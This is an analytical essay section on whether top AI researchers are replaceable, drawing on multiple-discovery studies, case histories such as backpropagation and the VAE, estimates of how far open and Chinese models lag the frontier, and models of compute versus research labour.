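A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are, because its compilers didn't also count the discoveries that had a single discoverer. Clancy collects studies that come closer to measuring this. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, researchers are beaten to a result on about 2.5 per cent of projects. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where teams file nearly every protein structure in the same archive before publication. There, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents the figure was about 0.02 per cent, based on formal disputes over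 who invented something first.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable design, and in 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one had succeeded or come close. He tried to exclude copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, began work on vulcanised rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter often couldn't be sure who had known what, and the same problem affects any count of this kind, including one for AI labs.

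The gap between 3 and 38 per cent probably exists because important problems attract more people. Clancy calculates the chance that a discovery remains unpublished if its discoverer gives up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰). At 10 per cent a year, it is only 12 per cent.

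On these figures, most papers have no backup, though the most important ideas usually do. Clancy makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of multiples, though he calls this weak evidence. The exception matters for AI because a successful release makes an idea's importance clear. After GPT-3, every lab could see how useful such a model was, so the number that soon had something similar is a poor guide to how many would have built one without seeing GPT-3 first.

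The Cold War came close to a real experiment, because it kept two large communities of mathematicians apart for decades. Whitty describes one simultaneous discovery from the period. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved that a certain kind of logic puzzle is as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and Leonid Levin in Moscow found roughly the same theorem at about the same time. But whole areas of mathematics developed on only one side. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whom Clancy quotes, describe subfields that grew up around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold in Moscow. American mathematicians did far less work in them than the size of their profession would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal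 of work on such problems.

### How many people were trying

Historians seldom know who tried and failed to make a discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, saw this as a limit on his own theory. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by avoiding "wasteful duplication". Allowing only one or a few grants per problem, he argued, might prevent even the first solution and make the discovery "anything but inevitable".

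Many failures can precede an invention that several people make independently, as with the mechanical reaper. Potter notes that people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first ran his. Counting only successful inventors such as McCormick, Obed Hussey and Patrick Bell makes the reaper look easier to invent than it was.

Merton's point bears on the difference between lab-level and field-level scarcity. Suppose 300 people are working on a problem and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving it within five years. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.90 per cent. If one person leaves, it rises to 4.95 per cent, so no individual matters much. If 270 leave, it rises to 74 per cent. Such a field would produce plenty of multiples, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the field could do without its 300 people.

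The other reservation concerns people of exceptional ability. Merton thought it a mistake to choose between a theory that credits every basic advance to genius and one that treats geniuses as dispensable. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to do so. He called the scientific genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His evidence was that the most eminent scientists took part in so many multiples. In the 1961 paper he went through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's publications and found 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned other scientists had also made. There were 30 of these scientists in total.

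So Kelvin was replaceable each time, but replacing him on all 32 occasions took 30 people, some as distinguished as Hermann von Helmholtz. A person can therefore be dispensable for every discovery and still make a large difference to the pace of science. This doesn't make Kelvin worth 30 scientists, since the others made many discoveries of their own. It is hard to tell from multiples how large the difference is, and some economists have instead studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies.

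Even a few such people can greatly change the chance that everyone fails. If ten of the 300 each have a 15 per cent chance of solving the problem and the other 290 each have a 1 per cent chance, that chance is 1.1 per cent. Without the ten it is 5.4 per cent, about five times as high, although the field has lost only a thirtieth of its staff. The remaining 290 would still probably solve this problem, but across hundreds of problems the loss of those ten would be noticeable.

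Merton also argued that it is useful for several people to make the same discovery. Scientists often overlook a new result even after publication, and each further announcement makes them more likely to take it up.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, the calculation at the heart of neural-network training, is a good example of an overlooked result. To improve a network, the training program has to know how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It could change the parameters one at a time and run the network again after each change, but a network with a million parameters would then need a million runs. Backpropagation gets all the answers in a single pass from the output back to the input, at the cost of perhaps two or three ordinary runs. It gives every unit j in the network an error signal

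δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σ wₖⱼ δₖ

where zⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of the function that the unit applies to it, and the sum runs over the units k that receive its output through connections of strength wₖⱼ. The effect on the error of a connection from unit i to unit j is then δⱼ times the output of unit i.

Control engineers such as Henry Kelley used backward calculations related to backpropagation for flight paths from 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the general method for computer programs in his 1970 master's thesis, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis and applied it to neural networks in print in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, Parker in an MIT report and LeCun in French. In October 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature*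 paper that made the method famous, and acknowledged in it that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently.

As far as anyone knows, these people mostly worked without knowledge of each other's versions, so none of them was indispensable to the idea. But for more than a decade after Linnainmaa's thesis, hardly anyone trained a neural network this way. Rumelhart and his colleagues gave other researchers a reason to care by showing that a network's hidden units could learn useful features by themselves. Without that result, LeCun or Parker might have convinced the field a year or two later, or the method might have gone unused for another decade. The list of inventors doesn't show which would have happened, because someone who had the idea could not necessarily have persuaded others to use it.

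### The variational autoencoder

The gap was much shorter for the variational autoencoder, which two teams developed independently. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted theirs 27 days later, on 16 January 2014.

An autoencoder compresses something, such as an image, into a short code and then rebuilds it from the code. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a mean m and a spread s for each number z in the code, and the program draws z at random from that range. After training, the decoder can turn new random codes into new images. The difficulty is that the training program has to work out how changes in m and s affect the result, and it can't run backpropagation through a random draw. Both papers solve this by moving the randomness outside:

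z = m + s × ε

Here ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve that doesn't depend on the network. If m is 2, s is 0.5 and ε is 1.2, then z is 2.6. Raising m by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and raising s by a small amount raises z by 1.2 times as much, so backpropagation works as usual.

In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling acknowledged that the DeepMind team had worked independently. The dates support this, because the two papers appeared 27 days apart, which is very little time to read a paper, rework the mathematics, run experiments and write them up. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla published a closely related method later in 2014. Without Kingma and Welling, the advance would therefore have come about a month later, and without either group, probably less than a year later.

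As with position interpolation, the idea took few resources to test. The researchers could try it on small images of handwritten digits, and the statistics behind it were already public. The case is also weaker evidence about the supply of talent than it seems. Kingma was on OpenAI's founding team in 2015 and later joined Anthropic, while his rivals were already at DeepMind. The co-discoverers all came from the kind of small pool that recruiters have in mind. The field could have done without either one of the teams, but the case doesn't show whether researchers outside that pool could have replaced both.

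### Gold medals two days apart

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems that require full proofs, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Students sat the 2025 exam on July 15 and 16. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. On July 21, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, using the proof-checking language Lean and taking up to three days on a single problem.

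Neither lab was responding to the other's result, because both had built their systems before the problems existed. But the two-day gap between their announcements was due to the calendar. Any lab ready by mid-July would have announced in the same week, whether it had reached that level in January or in early July, so one lab could have been up to several months behind the other in its research.

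The two efforts were less independent in their origins. Both built on the reasoning models of 2024, and both companies had recruited from the same circle of specialists. A gold medal at the Olympiad had also been a public goal for years, so both knew what to aim for. The result is good evidence against lab-level scarcity, since neither company needed the other's team, but it is little evidence either way on field-level scarcity, since both employ many of the most sought-after researchers.

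Within days, two outsiders, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that they had got correct solutions to five of the problems by having a model Google already sold repeatedly check and revise its own proofs. As with Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research, someone else, in this case Google, had done the hardest part of the work.

### When the finders are models

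The Olympiad solutions came from models. When two labs' models separately find the same result, that is mainly evidence that the labs have reached similar ability. It doesn't show that either lab could have built its model without its leading researchers.

Models also change what Merton's question about numbers means. When people search for a solution, the number of attempts depends on how many know enough and care enough to try. A lab with a capable model can set a thousand copies to work on the same problem, and can make as many attempts as its available chips allow.

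## How far followers trail the leaders

Fast replications tend to get more attention than slow ones. DeepSeek's R1 made headlines in January 2025, while a lab that is still a year and a half behind gets little coverage. To judge Premise 2 fairly, we need to know how long followers usually take.

### What it took to follow GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-documented early case. DeepMind's Gopher surpassed it within seven months, but Meta's replication, OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project lasted about 78 days, so most of the 23 months had passed before Meta's team began.

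Starting late made the work much cheaper. Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. By then, engineers had also published a good deal about training large models and released free software for it.

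Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle for groups that wanted a model like GPT-3, and machine-learning and engineering expertise as the second. Data and algorithmic ideas were smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas became public. He estimated that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as labour, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. But the labour figure covers only salaries, not the cost of finding good people, so it can't show how scarce they were.

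He also estimated how far money could make up for a lack of skill, since a team that wastes few runs and uses its chips efficiently needs less compute. With a compute budget of about $2 million, a group trying to replicate GPT-3 in 2022 would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With $10 million, it could have managed with about four people with a combined two years' experience training models of at least a billion parameters. This is evidence that the necessary skill was not confined to the top labs, but only for a model that was by then two years old.

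Few groups built a model like GPT-3 in those two years. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known one came from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university or a state body. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time he wrote.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, another group would have needed about six more months to either develop a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves with size. This is close to the counterfactual delay, although it assumes that OpenAI kept quiet rather than that it never existed. His 90% interval runs from 1 to 18 months, so OpenAI's researchers may have hardly affected the field's progress or may have brought it forward by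 a year and a half.

### How a gap in points becomes a gap in months

For newer models, the most complete record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models around them. One can measure a follower's distance from the frontier in points on a given day, or in the months since the best model was at the follower's level. If the frontier rises steadily, the two are related by

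lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year, so the same gap in points would have meant a lag more than twice as long.

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The formula converts this gap to 12 × 8 / 14, or 6.9 months, but Epoch AI published a lag of four months.

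Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It treats an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher best estimate instead, the average lag rises to six months. The remaining month could come from rounding and from the frontier moving in jumps.

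The choice of rule can change the measured lag by months, as the scores for 30 April 2026 show. The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at about 159.4. The frontier had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at about 153.5, so K2.6 was 5.4 months behind on best estimates. If K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in one resample out of twenty, the count would start instead with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the lag would be 4.6 months. If K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro that often, the count would start on 5 February, and the lag would be 2.8 months.

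Under this rule, the less certain a follower's score is, the more easily it counts as level with the leader, though the rule is reasonable in not reading much into small differences between scores. Six months is the better figure for Premise 2, because a model that beats another in one resample out of twenty has probably not matched it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by three months, or more exactly 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and by 7 points (interval 0 to 14). That estimate averaged the delay over the scores open models had already reached, so it left out the scores they had not yet reached. The 2026 estimate avoids this by using the best open model on each day. Because the method and the period both changed, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

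Using data from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14. The longest was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The average was twice the open-weight lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, partly because the best open models were American for part of the period. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a month after Anthropic released it. The rule for catching up was also stricter, as a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American score.

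### Public and private benchmarks

A developer can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, deliberately or by training on similar questions, but this is harder when the questions are secret. In spring 2026, a comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

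The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some "private" questions had also been exposed to closed labs, which could have helped those labs reach a given score earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference when it tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Based on nine benchmarks, CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as good as American models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

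CAISI's method treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Each additional 400 points on its reporting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5's expected success rate would be 93 per cent.

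The two models looked much closer on some tests than on others. On the public GPQA science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 Pro scored 90. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 78 and 44. Keeping PortBench's questions secret explains only part of this contrast. GPQA is also too easy for current models, and two scores near the maximum can't differ by much.

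The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.7 per cent on PortBench, compared with 60.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

### Hacking tests and longer tasks

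The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models of 2026 trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

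DeepSeek V4 Pro also did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. If the difference is real, the usual benchmarks understate how far followers are behind on the long tasks that companies now want agents to do.

AISI also pointed out that open models had not yet had time to match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That may be one reason the newest estimate is at the upper end of its range. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, includes a 16 October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in a very different skill, working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from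 photographs.

### Leading models that the public can't use

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Mythos Preview, for example, is not among the record-holders in Epoch AI's index. CAISI did test it, and it completed 57.2 per cent of the stages in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

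Followers may have unreleased models too, but a lab trying to prove it has caught up has more reason to publish quickly than a leader worried about misuse or helping competitors.

### Kimi K3 and the crowd at the top

In July 2026 some people thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. The result came from Arena (also known as LM Arena), a site where people vote between two models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The same article cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6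 Sol. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days, so on that ranking K3 was about five weeks behind.

K3 was ahead of the American labs in one skill, but other tests were less favourable. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, which put it 4.4 months behind the frontier, since GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March. In a joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

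Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that such unevenness is common. They studied Arena's rankings and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Over time, more models competed near the top. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept their particular strengths. Some of that improvement could be chance, because a model that scored low in one category through bad luck will usually do better there next time.

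The paper's theoretical model suggests why several labs might end up close together at the top even if they are not equally good. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as maths and coding, and tries to win as many comparisons with its rivals as it can for the cost. In one example, investing x in a skill produces ability a × log(1 + x), where a measures how productive the developer is. Ability then rises at a rate of a / (1 + x) per unit of investment, which shrinks as x grows.

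Suppose a leader has invested 9 units and a follower only 1. If they are equally productive, the follower gains five times as much from the next bit of investment, since a / 2 is five times a / 10. If the leader's researchers are twice as productive, the follower still gains two and a half times as much. The model ignores how labs actually do research, but it shows that a follower can close in on a leader that has better researchers, so a shrinking gap does not necessarily mean that the two teams are equally skilled.

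Arena's votes may also understate the gaps between models. When both answers are good, most people can't tell which model is better, even if one would do far better on a day's worth of work.

### The labs that take longer

An average lag for "open models" or "Chinese models" describes only the best follower on each date, which may be a different lab each time. The table gives individual labs' lags in 2026, calculated from Epoch AI's dated scores. Each lag starts at the release of the first model with a higher score.

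| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | First higher-scoring model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 2.3 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 155.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
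| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 28 April | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 July | 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 6.9 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 15 July | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

The individual lags are rough, because most of these scores could be off by about two points. If DeepSeek's model had scored just over one point higher, its lag would have been about five months, since the frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. Some labs also release small or cheap models that they never meant to be the best available. Still, scoring errors of that size are too small to explain why the lags range from two months to sixteen.

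Premise 2 holds easily among the three leading American labs. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the top score on the index passed from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and the lab that lost the lead was never far behind. Like the Olympiad gold medals, this is evidence only against scarcity at the level of labs.

The Chinese labs are a better test, because they have mostly matched American models without the American labs' staff. Their best models trailed by roughly four to nine months on most of these measures, and by longer on some private tests. That supports Premise 2 for overall capability, but the figures are release lags and don't show that the followers matched every skill. They also don't show that any well-funded lab could do the same. Mistral was more than a year behind, and Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist co-founded OpenAI, was about nine months behind.

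## Whether compute is the binding input

People who argue from fast replication often go further than saying that particular researchers are replaceable. If rivals can match every advance within months, they reason, good ideas must be plentiful, and labs must differ mainly in how many chips they have to test them. This conclusion could be wrong even if rivals do match every advance that quickly. An idea that is easy to copy may have been hard to think of. And even if ideas are plentiful, labs may be short of good data, or of people who can tell which of a hundred plausible ideas deserves an expensive experiment.

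Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models, because nobody has tested the question directly by giving some labs only more chips and others only more staff.

### What compute explains in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from a developer's "secret sauce", meaning techniques that it has and others lack. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Their equation is

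ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of yᵢ, the score of model i. On the right, cᵢ is the model's training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. δₜ is the gain shared by all models from the same period, νⱼ is the advantage of developer j, and εᵢ is the remainder specific to model i.

They estimate β_c at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. With ten times the compute, its log-odds rise to 0.79 and its odds to e^0.79, or 2.2 to 1, which is a score of about 69 per cent. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 83 per cent.

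Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. With compute and developer held equal, models from the last nine months of the data had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first year. The progress that all developers shared was therefore worth about a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5).

Compute at the frontier grew far more than that. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, scored 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last nine months, scored 84.6 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The table splits the rise between them into parts, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

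| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score more than it actually rose, because GPT-4.5 did poorly for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. They summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

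Technique mattered more among small models. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent needed one-fiftieth as much compute as the first model to do so. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the saving. But the smallest model was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

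All ten major developers got more out of their compute than small developers did, from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. The differences within companies were almost as large. A major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after adjustment for the developer and the period. That is the difference between scoring 50 per cent and 78 per cent on the exam. If secret sauce were mainly a body of knowledge that a company's best people apply to everything they build, the company's models should differ less in efficiency. However, some of the spread reflects models built for different purposes, and some is probably data error.

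### How firm the 80 to 90 per cent is

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai that they describe as very uncertain. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of the model's shortfall disappears. When they repeated the analysis without these estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

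A bigger problem is that extra compute seems to do less for large models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly 70 per cent, and shared progress is equivalent to a 50-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold. The sample is small, but these models are more like frontier models than the other 748 are.

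The estimates are also least certain for the companies that people argue about most. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. About 770 of the 809 models also derive from just 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent observations.

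The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the team could not count the compute they use while answering. When the team added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The omission is serious for this question. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which was a new use of compute as well as a new idea.

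Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, because they can pay for them. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The term νⱼ accounts for a developer that is better than others throughout the period. But if a lab's team improves while its compute grows, the equation can't separate the two effects, and β_c includes some of the team's contribution.

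Finally, comparing developers can't reveal the value of skills they all have. Each company in the data employed people who could train a language model, and their contribution is part of the constant β₀. The study is therefore evidence about lab-level scarcity, and fairly good evidence that no developer's private knowledge had an effect anywhere near that of a 5,000-fold increase in compute. It doesn't show how much the field would slow if the experts at all these companies stopped working.

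### How far researchers can stand in for chips

Whether compute is the binding input depends on how easily a lab can replace experiments with thought. A careful researcher may learn from one run what a careless one learns from five, but someone has to do the one run. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies it to AI research:

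Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace at which AI software improves. The weight on compute is α, which Forethought sets at 0.5. How well one input can replace the other depends on ρ, which economists usually convert into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ), however many researchers the lab adds.

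If ρ is −0.5 and a lab has ten times its original research labour but the same compute, the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.5))^(−2), or 2.3 times the original. The table gives the pace for other values.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
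| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | Unlimited |

ρ is hard to measure because, as the first row shows, doubling a lab's staff raises the pace by about the same amount whatever ρ is. The columns differ much only for staff increases that no lab has tried.

For the lab with ten times the labour and ρ at −0.5, compute is the binding input. Doubling its compute would raise the pace by 65 per cent, while doubling its labour would raise it by only 16 per cent. But losing nine-tenths of its research labour would cut the pace by 57 per cent. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't show that researchers hardly matter, because adding more researchers may help only a little even when losing the existing ones would slow the field badly.

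### Attempts to measure substitution

Researchers have tried to estimate σ from the way OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, a given amount of calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary. If the two inputs are easy to swap, labs should have responded by using a great deal more compute per employee. With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, the CES function implies

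ln(K / L) = constant + σ ln(w / r)

Fitting the model to the four labs gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute replace each other easily. But a test near the size of the largest models needs more compute every year, so the team also tried counting how many such experiments a lab had enough compute to run. In that version σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The team trusted the second version more, and so moved towards thinking that compute could hold research back.

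The data can't support much confidence in either answer. Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute went to research each year, so the team used one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always the same multiple of training compute. On that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, which largely determines the second result. One critic calculated that the team's figures implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, whereas OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone.

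Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee of their company got 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in research labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main obstacle, and one said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

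In the table's terms, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ anywhere from −1 to just below zero, so the interviews rule out very little. More usefully, the researchers said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, so more labour would help a lot there. One thought that fine-tuning, which uses little compute, was limited more by talent than by chips. If so, compute could be the binding input for pretraining while talent is the binding input for post-training at the same lab.

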